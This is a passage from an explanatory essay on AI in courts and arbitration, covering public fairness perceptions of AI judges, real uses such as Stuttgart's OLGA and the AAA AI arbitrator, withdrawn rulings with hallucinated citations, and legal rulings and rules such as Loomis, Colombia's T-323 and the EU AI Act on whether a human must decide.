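Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, tested how 4,250 people in Germany responded to the reasons given for decisions by public authorities, not courts. The cases involved an Afghan asylum seeker in Cologne who wanted to move to Hamburg to be near his sister, a mother who wanted a bilingual day-care place for her daughter, and a student who applied for a master's degree in psychology.

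Some participants saw only the outcome. Others also saw either the general criteria or a bare statement that the decision followed the applicable regulations. The fullest versions applied the criteria to the individual, giving either the cause of the outcome or a change that would have reversed it. For example, the authority might tell the asylum seeker that a sister does not count as close family, or that it would have let him move if he had been joining his wife.

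Decisions seemed fairer when they came with reasons about the individual rather than general criteria. These reasons improved the perceived fairness of automated decisions more than that of human ones, which narrowed the gap between the two and in some cases effectively closed it. In the American experiments, by contrast, an understandable decision helped human and machine judges about equally. This may be because the Germans read actual reasons, while the Americans read only that the process was easy to follow.

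Participants in such a study cannot tell whether a reason produced the decision, so a reason that played no part in the decision might raise the ratings just as much. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a government could design hearings that never change the result and explanations that are "placatory but untrue".

### A human signature

Involving a human judge seems to close the gap in perceived fairness with much less effort. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, ran two experiments on sentencing, bail and arbitration with 7,651 participants. People again thought an algorithm less fair than a human judge, but the gap disappeared when a human judge reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and made the final decision, even if the review was minimal. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, also found that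 people rated joint decisions about as fair as human ones, though their experiment had only 264 participants and could have missed a modest difference.

These results seem to conflict with Avery's finding that people respected an opinion less even when the court had used AI only for research. The difference may arise because the studies asked different questions. People can think a judge followed a fair procedure and still be less inclined to let the opinion shape their own morals. If so, a human judge's signature may make a trial look fair without fully preserving the law's moral influence.

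In the 2026 experiments, the signature closed the gap completely for White and conservative participants but only partly for Black liberals. In a talk on this research, *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, Hermstrüwer (2026) reported that Black participants rated courts that combined a judge with an algorithm as less fair than White participants did.

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, summarises a 2024 American study by Kim and Peng, which found that racial and ethnic minorities approved of AI judges more than the majority did, although people in general preferred human ones. Some members of minorities may trust human judges less, and so see less disadvantage in being judged by an algorithm and find a judge's review of its rulings less reassuring. This is a guess, but researchers could easily test it by asking participants whether they trust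 their local courts and comparing how strongly each group prefers human judges. In experiments on allocating scarce resources, people preferred human decision-makers until researchers drew attention to human bias, and then the preference reversed.

### What the stories leave out

Participants in these experiments had nothing to lose from the rulings, and people may answer differently when they do. In a laboratory game played for real money, players could keep their money or pay it into a common fund. Those who held some back had to pay a fine and could choose whether a computer or another person imposed it. Players who had held back a lot preferred the computer when they didn't know how severe the fine would be.

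Players rated fines from a person and from a computer as about equally fair, except that they thought a mild fine was fairer from a person who could have chosen a severe one than from a computer. This fits the view that mercy matters partly because somebody chose to show it, though the sums were small and a fine in a game is very different from a criminal sentence.

John Smith's story also leaves out cost and delay. A claimant who faces a long wait for a judge might choose the machine even if they think the judge would be fairer. Businesses that agree to AI arbitration make this kind of choice, which a rating from 1 to 7 doesn't capture.

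Familiarity with AI could also change people's answers. The robot court experiments took place in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so few participants could have seen software write a legal opinion. The gap still appears in work published in 2026, so a few years of chatbot use have not removed it. The experiments differ in their questions and participants, so comparing their results can't show whether the gap is shrinking. To find out, researchers would have to put the same story to similar groups every year, or ask people in a place where machines had been deciding cases for some time.

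Avery accepts that courts have adopted AI without a measurable fall in public trust, but he replies that it is early and that much of this use is hidden from the public. If people lose respect for rulings only when they know about the AI, a court could avoid that loss by keeping quiet. Its rulings would then keep their standing only because people were mistaken about how the court made them.

### When acceptance and justification come apart

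People can accept a ruling that is not justified. Suppose a bail algorithm wrongly recommends jail for 30 of every 100 defendants, and a judge who glances at each recommendation corrects one of the mistakes. The 2026 experiments suggest that many people would think this procedure as fair as an ordinary court, even though it would still wrongly jail 29 of every 100 defendants. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues call this danger "human-washing".

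A ruling can also be justified without being accepted. When the US Supreme Court struck down bans on interracial marriage in 1967, most Americans disapproved of such marriages, and few people now think the court should have waited for public opinion to change. Likewise, public dislike of a machine's ruling doesn't show that the ruling is wrong or that the loser has no reason to obey it.

Acceptance still matters, because people obey the law partly because they think it fair. Chen and colleagues warn that people may be less willing to comply with robot judges. Suppose again that a judge decides 80 of 100 cases correctly and a machine decides 90, but that losers obey 95 percent of the judge's rulings and only 80 percent of the machine's. If obedience doesn't depend on whether a ruling is correct, people would follow 76 of the judge's correct rulings and 72 of the machine's. The machine would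 do better only if losers obeyed more than about 84 percent of its rulings. The experiments can't show whether they would, because they measured how fair people thought the rulings were, not whether anyone would obey them.

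## How courts and arbitrators use AI now

Participants in those experiments rated imaginary courts. In real courts, a person still signs almost every ruling, but AI may have done anything from checking a citation to writing the court's reasons. The losing party usually can't tell what AI did.

### What judges report

In December 2025, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026, *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*) emailed a questionnaire to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 judges in the US federal bankruptcy, trial and appeal courts, and 112 replied. More than 60 percent of respondents had used AI in their work, but only 22.4 percent used it weekly or daily. They used the AI features of legal databases such as Westlaw more than general chatbots such as ChatGPT.

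Judges most often reported using AI for legal research (30 percent), followed by document review (15.5 percent). Five judges said that AI informed their decisions, and two selected "make decisions", which may have meant anything from choosing a hearing date to deciding a claim.

Nearly four in five of the sampled judges didn't reply. The share of AI users in the whole sample could therefore be anywhere from 14 percent, if none of those judges used AI, to 91 percent, if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but judges with strong opinions about AI may have been more willing to reply. Only six appeal judges replied, so the survey provides very little evidence about the courts that set most precedents.

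Almost 40 percent of judges reported that others in their chambers used AI for legal research, though two wrote that they weren't sure what their staff did. One judge's law clerk finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, had an AI tool write one on the same question. The AI's memo cited 11 cases, 10 of which did not exist. A fifth of judges formally ban their staff from using AI, while about a quarter have no official policy.

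Judges' accounts of their own AI use can be unreliable. In one questionnaire, fifteen judges said they didn't use AI in their work after reporting that they used at least one of the listed tools. Some of them may not think of a database's search feature as AI. The Verge describes a review by Daniel Ho and Helena Lyng-Olsen that found a wider range of uses. Court staff use AI to classify filings and scan social media for threats to judges, and some judges or their clerks have asked it to translate, predict how a case might end or analyse the law.

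### Two rulings withdrawn in 2025

In July 2025, two US federal judges withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out errors in them. Senator Charles Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked both judges whether AI had caused the errors, and each replied in October that a member of their staff had used it.

Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey ruled on 30 June in a securities case against the company CorMedix. Three weeks later, the defendants' lawyers alleged that the ruling attributed statements to the defendants that they had not made, quoted passages that the cited decisions don't contain and misstated the outcomes of earlier cases (Grassley, 2025). Neals (2025) explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission, and that the court had published an early draft by mistake, before the usual checks. His chambers already banned such use, but only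 by word of mouth, and he has since put the ban in writing.

Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi issued a temporary order on 20 July in a challenge to a state law on diversity programmes. According to Wingate (2025), a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to pull together information from the case file. The court published the draft unchecked, which Wingate called "a lapse in human oversight", and he replaced the order three days later. A second clerk now reviews every draft, and staff attach a printed copy of each case it cites. Appeal judges later dissolved his injunction in the same case.

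Both explanations are partly reassuring, because an ordinary citation check would probably have caught an invented quotation. But they also mean that each court issued a ruling in a judge's name that, by his own account, had not been through his review. Neither judge said whether he had read the draft before the court published it. The new checks also deal mainly with the mistakes that are easiest to find. A printed copy of a case shows that the case exists, but not whether the clerk or a chatbot thought of the argument that relies on it.

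The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025), which supports the federal judiciary, sent judges interim guidance at the end of July, warning them against delegating decisions to AI. In these two cases, nobody had openly delegated a decision. Each time, a junior member of staff had asked a chatbot for help, and the resulting text had reached the judge.

### Mass claims in Germany

German courts have taken a more planned approach with OLGA, an assistant for judges at the Higher Regional Court in Stuttgart. Spoenle explains in *Artificial intelligence in proceedings relating to the so-called 'Dieselgate' scandal* that thousands of car buyers had sued manufacturers over software that allegedly cut diesel emissions only during official tests. In 2023, more than 13,000 appeals in these cases were waiting before four panels. Law firms had built many of them from the same templates, and a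 single appeal could run to more than 180 pages.

The court developed OLGA with IBM in 2022. For each appeal, the program searches the first judgment and both sides' arguments for facts such as the type of engine, the emissions standard and whether the manufacturer had recalled the car. Judges chose the facts it looks for and the categories it sorts cases into. The judges can then handle similar appeals together and open the passage each fact came from. If a panel decides to reject a hopeless appeal without a hearing, OLGA inserts the details of the case into a decision the judges wrote in advance.

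In 2023 the European Court of Justice and then Germany's Federal Court of Justice changed the law so that buyers could claim 5 to 15 percent of the price even if the manufacturer had not deceived them on purpose. A program trained on earlier rulings might have missed the change. With OLGA, the judges redefined the categories and the facts to collect, and the new law applied to every pending case.

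The change also meant that OLGA had to do calculations. A buyer has no loss left to claim if the value of her use of the car plus its current value exceeds what she paid. Suppose she paid €30,000 and has had €14,000 worth of driving. If the car is valued at €17,000, the total is €31,000 and she gets nothing. If it is really worth only €15,000, the total is €29,000 and she may have a claim. OLGA takes the car's current value from a commercial database, which German procedure accepts as a basis for estimating damages. That value can decide the case, but a judge will not find an error in the value by checking OLGA's output against the case file.

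Stuttgart's judges had received more than 28,000 diesel appeals, and fewer than 5,000 remained by autumn 2025. OLGA probably helped, but the drop doesn't show how much, because the Federal Court of Justice had by then settled the main legal question and fewer new claims were coming in.

Baden-Württemberg's justice ministry distinguishes between assisting judges and suggesting results. In its reply to members of the state parliament, *Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz (KI) in der Justiz Baden-Württemberg* (Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, 2025), the ministry confirmed that judges in Stuttgart and Karlsruhe used OLGA and added that it was not pursuing systems that propose decisions. But the program comes close to proposing a decision when it works out that a buyer has no remaining loss, sends the case to the judges as one that must fail and fills in the standard rejection. The judge still decides,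 but starts from a likely answer.

Frauke is a similar project in Frankfurt for airline passengers' claims. IBM (2024) lists it as an electronic "judgment configurator", so it concentrates on the text of the judgment, whereas OLGA began by sorting files. The Oberlandesgericht Celle, another higher regional court, says such programs help judges before they decide. Flight claims suit these programs because nearly all of them involve the same few facts, such as the length of the delay.

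### Drafting and sentencing in China

China's "smart courts" combine several functions, offering AI for searching case law, processing documents and predicting decisions, according to Gültekin-Várkonyi (2025), in *AI Literacy for Legal AI Systems*. In a Shenzhen court, judges chose the result first, and a language model then wrote the reasons for them to check.

Some Chinese courts also have software that compares a proposed sentence with those in similar past cases and warns the judge if it is unusual. China's Supreme People's Court told courts in 2022 that AI output may serve only as a reference and that judges must make the decisions, so a judge may formally ignore the warning. But if 90 of 100 similar burglars received between two and three years, a judge who wants to give one of them six months may have to justify that sentence to her superiors. Such software could catch careless or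 corrupt sentences, but it could also discourage judges from showing mercy when an unusual case deserves it.

### The Estonian robot judge

Estonia is reputed to have gone much further. In March 2019 *Wired* reported that Estonia's justice ministry had asked the country's chief data officer, Ott Velsberg, to design a "robot judge" for small claims. Pages such as the World Economic Forum's *Estonia is building a 'robot judge' to help clear a legal backlog* (2019) spread the story and added that a human judge would be able to revise the decisions.

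In *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022), the Estonian Ministry of Justice eventually called the *Wired* article "misleading" and said that the public sector had never had a project to develop an AI judge, or even the ambition. The ministry was using machine learning to transcribe hearings and to remove names from published decisions. It also planned to automate payment orders, which account for about half of Estonia's civil cases. In this kind of procedure, a creditor claims a fixed sum and the court orders the debtor to pay. If the debtor objects, the dispute can go to an ordinary court.

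According to the AI Justice Atlas (2026), a University of Oxford project, by March 2026 Estonia had a semi-automated procedure for claims of up to €8,000, in which a computer automatically issues orders based on what the parties have entered. These orders come closer to a ruling without a judge than anything in Stuttgart, but the program follows steps laid down by Parliament and needs none of the intelligence promised in the *Wired* story.

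The debtor is best placed to check such an order. Suppose a gym claims €300 from a former member who cancelled on time. If she objects, a person will review the dispute. But if the notice goes to an old address, or she doesn't understand it, she may end up owing money that a judge would not have awarded. In 2022 officials still checked debtors' addresses partly by hand, and that check may matter more to the fairness of the system than how advanced the software is.

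### The AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association, a private body that administers disputes outside the courts, has given AI a larger part in writing decisions. In November 2025 it opened its AI arbitrator to two-party construction cases decided on documents alone (*AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). A typical case might be a builder's claim against a property owner for unpaid work. No witnesses testify, so the arbitrator doesn't have to judge whether anyone is lying.

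The association built the system on OpenAI's models. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, reports that it trained the arbitrator on more than 1,500 construction awards, which are the rulings that arbitrators issue. The system also refers to the association's handbooks on how arbitrators assess a case. A case goes through four stages:

1. Each side submits its arguments, evidence and legal authorities. The system summarises them, and each side confirms or corrects the summary.
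2. The system sets out the claims, a timeline and the main issues, such as whether the parties had a valid contract. Both sides can comment, and the human arbitrator receives their comments.
3. The arbitrator goes through the issues on a series of screens, accepting or editing each one. The system then analyses every issue, and the arbitrator can respond to the analysis.
4. The system drafts an award with reasons. The arbitrator edits it, signs it and issues it.

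The parties' role ends with the second stage. According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, they never see the system's analysis of the issues or its draft award. Suppose the builder says the owner approved extra work by email, and the owner says he only asked for a price. If the summary records an approval, the owner can correct it. But if the later analysis treats his request for a price as approval, he will find out only when he reads the final award, and he won't know whether the arbitrator reached that view herself or kept the system's.

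The human check also depends on what the arbitrator reads. In an ordinary case she might have to start with hundreds of pages, but here she receives summaries along with the parties' comments. She saves time partly by reading less of the evidence. The parties are good at noticing when a summary misstates their own case, which makes this less risky than relying on a clerk's summary that nobody else sees. They are less likely to notice that a document neither of them stressed should have changed the result.

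Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan who led the association when it launched the system, told The Verge that parties like that it makes them feel heard. This fits the experiments in which a hearing made an algorithm's decision seem fairer. She also argues that most small businesses can't afford legal help and that a single dispute can ruin them. A cheap ruling would be worth a lot to a builder who would otherwise write off an unpaid debt.

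So far, the published savings are weak evidence of how the system performs in real cases. The American Arbitration Association's website attributes a gain of 20 to 25 percent in speed and at least 35 percent in cost to "early results," but the association printed almost the same figures in a leaflet in October 2025, before the system launched (American Arbitration Association, 2025). Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the system had not issued its first award as of March 2026, so there were no finished cases to test the figures against. The association has also projected that cases which usually take 60 to 75 days will take 30 to 45, a gain of 40 to 50 percent, so at least one of the two forecasts must be wrong.

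The association also offers a simulator that gives a non-binding prediction of the outcome from one side's papers. It hopes that trying the simulator will make people less wary of the AI arbitrator. The prediction may mislead a builder, because it is based only on his papers and the owner may have a good answer to them. In the American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026), a survey with the legal research company Jus Mundi, arbitration professionals who regularly used AI trusted it more than those who did not. Using AI may have increased their trust, but people who already trusted AI were also more likely to use it.

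### What consent changes

A court has power over a defendant whether or not she consents, while an arbitrator's power comes from the parties' agreement to arbitrate. Both parties must agree again to use the AI version, and a speaker from the association said at a law firm's webinar that "no one can force you to do it." If either refuses, the case goes to an ordinary arbitration.

If the losing party asks why the award binds her, the other side can point out that she signed the agreement and so accepted this way of deciding, with its risks, before she knew the result. The cyclist in the park never got such an answer. This argument from consent doesn't depend on whether the system reasons or is conscious, and it would work almost as well if the parties had agreed to toss a coin.

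The need for consent also helps explain why the system had produced no awards after several months. A property owner who owes a builder money has little reason to agree to a faster process once a dispute has begun. The parties are more likely to agree beforehand, in the contract, when neither expects to be the one who owes. But a homeowner who signs a builder's standard form may never notice the clause, and if every builder in town uses it, she can't really refuse. Her consent would then do little to justify the award. The larger the difference in power between the parties, the more an AI arbitrator needs the safeguards of a court.

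People who agree to arbitration also give up much of their right to appeal. Courts in many countries will cancel an award if the procedure was unfair, but not just because the arbitrator got the law wrong. If an AI system misreads a contract and the arbitrator doesn't notice, the mistake may be final. But an award generally sets no precedent, so a bad one harms only the people who agreed to arbitrate. McCormack herself thinks that criminal cases and citizens' claims against the government belong in public courts.

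### What a signature can't show

In August 2025 a Quebec arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, rejected a medical clinic's claim for C$1,225,000 because it had missed a 90-day deadline. The clinic's side found that every legal authority in his award was fictitious, including three court decisions and an article attributed to a real professor. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) reports that the Quebec Superior Court annulled the award in April 2026 and ordered the parties to appoint a new arbitrator. The court concluded that Jeanniot had probably handed his decision over to an AI tool, but it did not hold that the result was wrong.

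Jeanniot, however, told a trade publication that he had drafted the award himself from the facts and the contract, and had then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities without changing the reasoning. He admitted that he hadn't checked them. He had an obvious interest in giving this account, but it could be true, since an arbitrator can decide a point like the missed deadline without any authorities. The award could have read the same whether the AI decided the case or only added authorities to his decision.

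The court at least had invented cases as evidence. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could detect too much reliance on AI without such errors. As models improve and tools check citations automatically, these errors, and the evidence they provide, will become rarer even if reliance grows. Honest judges' use of AI is also hard to check. Lord Justice Birss probably did know the answer before he asked ChatGPT, but nobody could have confirmed that from the judgment.

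It would help a little if the AI arbitrator's screens logged how long the human arbitrator spent on each issue and what she changed. If she accepted 96 of 100 drafts unaltered after two minutes each, people would be right to worry, but if she took two hours over each, the drafts might simply have been good. Even two hours of reading doesn't guarantee independence, given how often experienced radiologists followed a wrong suggestion. The association says that its arbitrators disagree with the AI about as often as they would with another human arbitrator, which is encouraging only if they form their own view before they see the AI's draft.

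An arbitration body could measure the influence of the AI's draft by withholding it in some randomly chosen cases until the arbitrator has written down a provisional result. This would only show how arbitrators behave on average, so a builder who lost would still not know whether the draft had determined the result in his case.

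## What courts and lawmakers say about who must decide

The Quebec court annulled Jeanniot's award because it thought he had handed over his decision, without finding that the decision was wrong. Courts and lawmakers elsewhere have also had to say how much of a ruling a judge may leave to a machine, and most insist that a person must decide. They give four kinds of reason: a machine may be inaccurate; nobody may be accountable for its decisions; the parties may lose their right to be heard, which includes the chance to challenge whatever the ruling rests on; and the law gives the power to decide to the holder of a judicial office, who may not pass it on.

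### A risk score at sentencing

In 2013 prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to lesser charges, including attempting to flee the police. Before sentencing, the judge received scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely an offender is to commit another crime by comparing him with people who have similar histories. It rated Loomis a high risk. The judge mentioned this rating when he sentenced Loomis to six years.

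Loomis appealed, arguing that he could not challenge the scores' scientific validity because the company behind COMPAS kept its formula secret. He also objected that the scores took his gender into account and described groups, although he had a right to a sentence based on his own case. The state's highest court rejected these arguments in *State v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that he could check the answers and criminal record used to calculate the scores, even if he couldn't check how the program weighed them. It also reasoned that a program that ignored gender would be less accurate, because men reoffend more often than women.

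The court allowed the scores while "circumscribing" their use, Justice Ann Walsh Bradley wrote in a passage quoted in Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*. A judge may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give other reasons that support the sentence on their own. Officials must also attach warnings to the scores, including that the formula is secret, that nobody has validated the program on Wisconsin's offenders, and that some studies suggest it may rate minority offenders as riskier than they are.

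*Algorithmic Injustice*, a law journal article, argues that the court failed to protect Loomis's right to due process. The requirement that judges give independent reasons is the weakest of the limits. Suppose an offender's record would justify any sentence between four and seven years. A judge who would have chosen five sees a high score and chooses six. She can honestly write that the record supports six years, and nobody reading her reasons can tell that the score added a year. In Loomis's case, the trial judge said he would have given the same sentence without the scores. He may well have been right, but people are bad at knowing what influenced them.

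The Wisconsin court treated the score as evidence, much like an expert's report, and worried mainly about whether it was accurate and whether the defendant could challenge it. A published formula and a good local study would address most of those worries, so the ruling gives little reason to keep a human judge if the program improves. The remaining concern is that even an accurate score describes people who resemble the defendant rather than the defendant.

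### A judge who asked ChatGPT four questions

A Colombian mother, whom the courts call Blanca, asked her son's health insurer to stop charging fees for his autism therapy and to pay for his travel to it. A local judge ruled for her in December 2022, and so did an appeal judge in January 2023. The appeal judge had asked ChatGPT four questions, including whether an autistic child is exempt from the fees and whether courts should grant such claims. He copied the answers into his ruling.

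In *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024), Colombia's Corte Constitucional considered whether a judge or a machine had decided a case. Colombians have a right to a "natural judge", meaning an independent and impartial judge to whom the law gave the case before the dispute arose. The court held that this judge must be human. If an AI system makes the decision without a judge's own assessment, the ruling is invalid, however simple the case. Judges also violate the right if they let AI replace their reasoning when they interpret the facts, weigh the evidence or justify the result. They may use AI to manage files, find precedents, or correct and summarise texts, as long as someone checks the output.

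The appeal judge's ruling survived because in it he stated his view, identified the law and the closest precedent, and resolved the case before mentioning his questions to ChatGPT. But the order of steps in a written ruling is weak evidence of the order in which the judge took them. Jeanniot also said he had decided before turning to AI, and the Quebec court concluded that he probably hadn't.

ChatGPT had told the appeal judge that Colombian law exempted autistic children from the fees. More than a year later, the constitutional court's staff repeated the judge's questions. When one staff member asked the identical question, ChatGPT answered that the rules varied from country to country. When another claimed to be a Colombian labour judge, it answered that the exemption could depend on the type of disability and the family's finances. It is impossible to tell from so few answers whether the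 wording, chance or changes to the software caused the differences, but they show that the appeal judge was unwise to rely on a single reply.

ChatGPT's reply to the appeal judge was also the most accurate of the three. The constitutional court agreed that the boy was exempt, but it relied on two laws and a decree, whereas ChatGPT had cited a different law, from 2015. The judge had therefore received the right result with doubtful reasons, a problem that checking only the result would miss.

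The court's staff also asked ChatGPT whether it could issue a judicial decision. The answer was no, and the court took this as a sign that the tool knew its limits, although a model's descriptions of itself are poor evidence.

The court's main argument for a human judge comes from the rules on who may hold the office. The constitution requires members of the highest courts to be Colombian by birth and to be lawyers, and a 1996 statute sets similar conditions for other judges. The drafters clearly had people in mind, much as Volokh thinks the US constitution assumes human judges, but the rules give no reason for requiring a human. They also exclude a Peruvian law professor, which doesn't mean she can't reason about Colombian law. The court added that a machine judge would raise problems it called impossible to resolve, but it didn't name them in this passage.

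The court also reasoned that invented sources could make a ruling's justification false, and that biased training data could make a judge partial without his knowing it. It said judges must disclose how they used AI, because the losing party cannot challenge AI use she doesn't know about. These reasons depend partly on the technology, and the court was examining ChatGPT 3.5, which was already old. It acknowledged that its guidance would need reconsidering as the law and the technology developed.

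### An aside about outsourcing

American judges have said less about the question, and one of their best-known remarks is in a footnote to the Fifth Circuit's *La Union del Pueblo Entero v. Abbott* (2026). The appeal panel reversed a decision by Xavier Rodriguez, a federal trial judge who had blocked a Texas law against paying people to press voters for support while the voters have their ballots in front of them. In the footnote, Judge Edith Jones noted that Rodriguez had told the *Wall Street Journal* about using AI in some work on a Texas election case, though she wasn't certain that it was this one. She quoted Senator Grassley's view that AI must not replace legal judgement, and added that the public must not perceive that federal judges "outsource our judgment to AI tools".

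Legal Tech Monitor's *A curious footnote misses the point on judicial use of AI* (2026) replies that the newspaper's account showed Rodriguez using AI wisely and responsibly. Whether or not he did, the footnote sets no rule. The panel reversed his decision because it disagreed with him about the constitution, and the only authority Jones cited on AI was a speech in the Senate. Her concern with public perception could also discourage judges from disclosing that they use AI, since a judge who had told no newspaper about it would have avoided the criticism.

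The panel didn't need to know whether Rodriguez had used AI, because American appeals courts decide questions of law for themselves. They overturn findings of fact only for clear error, partly because the trial judge saw the witnesses. If a trial judge let a model decide from a transcript which witness to believe, the appeals court would still defer to her because she saw the witnesses, even though she hadn't judged their credibility herself. Secret reliance on AI is therefore more dangerous in a dispute about what happened than in one about what a statute means.

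### What immunity decides

In *Phillips v. Parlade*, a man sued a Nevada state judge, alleging that she relied wholly on AI to rule in his case. American judges are immune from such lawsuits, even if they act maliciously or exceed their authority. The two exceptions are acts that are not judicial and cases in which the judge clearly had no jurisdiction at all. The man argued that both exceptions applied, because a ruling without any human thought was not a judicial act and a judge had no power to delegate her whole decision.

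Judge Gloria Navarro, of the federal trial court in Nevada, dismissed the claim in August 2026. She considered whether issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function, whether the events took place in the judge's chambers, whether the dispute concerned a case before that judge, and whether it arose from dealings with the judge as a judge. These questions concern the type of act and its setting, so the result would be the same whether a judge thought for a week or pasted in a chatbot's answer unread.

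Immunity only protects a judge from having to defend a lawsuit or pay damages. Navarro did not find that the allegation was true, that a judge may delegate a decision to AI, or that the state ruling was sound. Volokh, writing in Reason, points out that the man could still raise his objection on appeal or in disciplinary proceedings. The American and Colombian answers are therefore compatible, since a court could hold both that a ruling is invalid because a machine made it and that nobody may sue the judge who signed it.

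Judges have immunity because almost every case has a loser, and judges who feared being sued would favour whichever side was more likely to sue. This is a good reason, but immunity weakens the argument that people need a human judge so that someone can be held responsible for mistakes. It also protected the Indiana judge in the sterilisation case. Appeals, discipline and public criticism are still possible, and all work much better when people know how the judge reached the decision.

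### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act (European Union, 2024) doesn't ban AI judges, but it lists as "high-risk" the systems that help a court to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to the facts. It also covers similar systems in arbitration, so an AI arbitrator like the American one would probably count as high-risk if people used it in Europe. Administrative tools, such as software that removes names from judgments, are not high-risk. Makers of high-risk systems must test them for accuracy, manage their risks, keep records and design them so that a person can oversee and override them.

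The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how it interprets these categories. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, human involvement does not take a system off the high-risk list, so a court couldn't avoid the rules just because a judge signs every ruling. Another firm, Cuatrecasas, notes that the guidelines exclude tools used by lawyers, who don't act on a court's behalf. A lawyer's software could therefore shape the arguments in a case without meeting these rules, although the judge and opposing lawyer could test those arguments.

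These duties don't yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect six days earlier. The new date for systems in courts is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that some systems already on the market by then will have a grace period.

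The act's clearest statement about who must decide is in Recital 61 of its preamble, which says that AI may support judges but that "final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't bind anyone on their own. The act's list of high-risk systems refers to those that "assist" a court, and it is unclear where a system that replaced the court would fit. The drafters cited bias, error and opacity as reasons for treating court systems as high-risk, but they gave no reason for saying that humans must make the final decision.

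Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR applies to courts as well as companies, although data protection authorities may not supervise courts' judicial work, and a separate directive deals with criminal cases. Article 22 makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly agreed to, or that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Estonia's automatic payment orders can rely on the last exception, since debtors can object to them.

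Article 22 raises the question of how much a person must do before a decision stops being "solely" automated. In 2023 the European Court of Justice held that a German credit agency's scoring was itself an automated decision if lenders relied heavily on the score when deciding on loans. A judge who nearly always followed a program's recommendation might be in the same position as those lenders, even though she signed the decision herself. The court has not applied this reasoning to judges, but how heavily a person relies on the program is a better test than whether a person was formally involved.

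Article 22 of the GDPR protects people mainly through the right to be heard. When a company relies on a contract or consent to automate a decision, the person affected can ask for human intervention, express her view and contest the decision, but she can't insist that a person decide from the start.

### Guidance to judges

The English judiciary first published guidance on AI in December 2023 and has revised it since. Under the guidance, judges are personally responsible for whatever they issue in their own name, but they generally don't have to describe the research behind a judgment. Under the interim guidance for US federal courts, users are likewise accountable for work that AI helped to produce, and should consider whether to disclose its use. The Colombian court took the stricter view that judges must disclose when they have used AI and explain what part it played. English judges may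 be just as careful, but the losing party is less likely to find out if one wasn't. Lord Justice Birss's use of ChatGPT, for example, became public because he chose to mention it.

In July 2025 India's Kerala High Court told the state's district judges not to use AI to reach findings or decide cases under any circumstances. Judges of India's Supreme Court have made the same point in speeches, which have no legal force. Justice N.V. Anjaria said that AI can identify patterns across hundreds of cases but cannot decide what should happen in one of them, according to IANS's *AI can assist justice delivery, but cannot be decision-maker* (2026). His distinction resembles Loomis's complaint about group data, and it applies better to statistical predictors than to a language model given the whole case file.

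The Association of European Administrative Judges, whose members hear disputes between people and public authorities, declared in its *Ljubljana Statement on AI* (2025) that AI "shall never replace human judges" and called justice "fundamentally a human-driven activity". It said that the exchanges between the court, the parties and their lawyers are essential, and that AI should not offer a "simulacrum of decision-making". It also wanted public authorities to tell the court when they had used AI to make the decision under challenge, which would give people something concrete to dispute.

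The same statement weakens the argument from accountability. It says that judges can't be liable for faults in AI tools that the justice system provides, and that using such tools should not fall under judicial ethics. It is fair not to punish a judge for a hidden software fault. But if her role is to answer for the ruling, people will want to know who answers for it when the fault decides their case. Losano (2026), in *La inteligencia artificial y el derecho fundamental al juez natural*, asks whether the judge who signs or the program's creator is responsible for such errors.

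### Why the judge must be human

Of the texts above, the Ljubljana Statement comes closest to explaining why the judge must be a person, because it treats the exchange between people in court as part of justice. But it is a short declaration, and judges have an obvious interest in its conclusion. The Colombian ruling has far more legal weight, but on this point it mainly shows that the law already requires a human judge. None of the texts depends on whether a machine can be conscious or reason from law, the questions that divide Davis, Afrouzi and their critics.

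This is partly because courts usually avoid settling questions that a case doesn't raise. Loomis objected to a score, Blanca wanted her son's therapy, and no government had tried to appoint a machine. The courts' concerns about accuracy, accountability and the right to be heard were enough to decide these cases, but a better machine, a duty of disclosure and a right of appeal could address many of those concerns. The argument from the office does not weaken as machines improve, but it depends on rules about who may hold the office, which lawmakers can change.

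### Whether a parliament could appoint a machine

Lawmakers could allow AI to decide cases more easily in some countries than in others. Colombia would probably need to amend its constitution as well as its 1996 statute. Even an amendment might not be enough, because the constitutional court has held since 2003 that Congress may amend the constitution but not replace its essential elements. The court could decide that having a human judge is one of those elements, perhaps by reasoning from its remark that human decision is irreplaceable.

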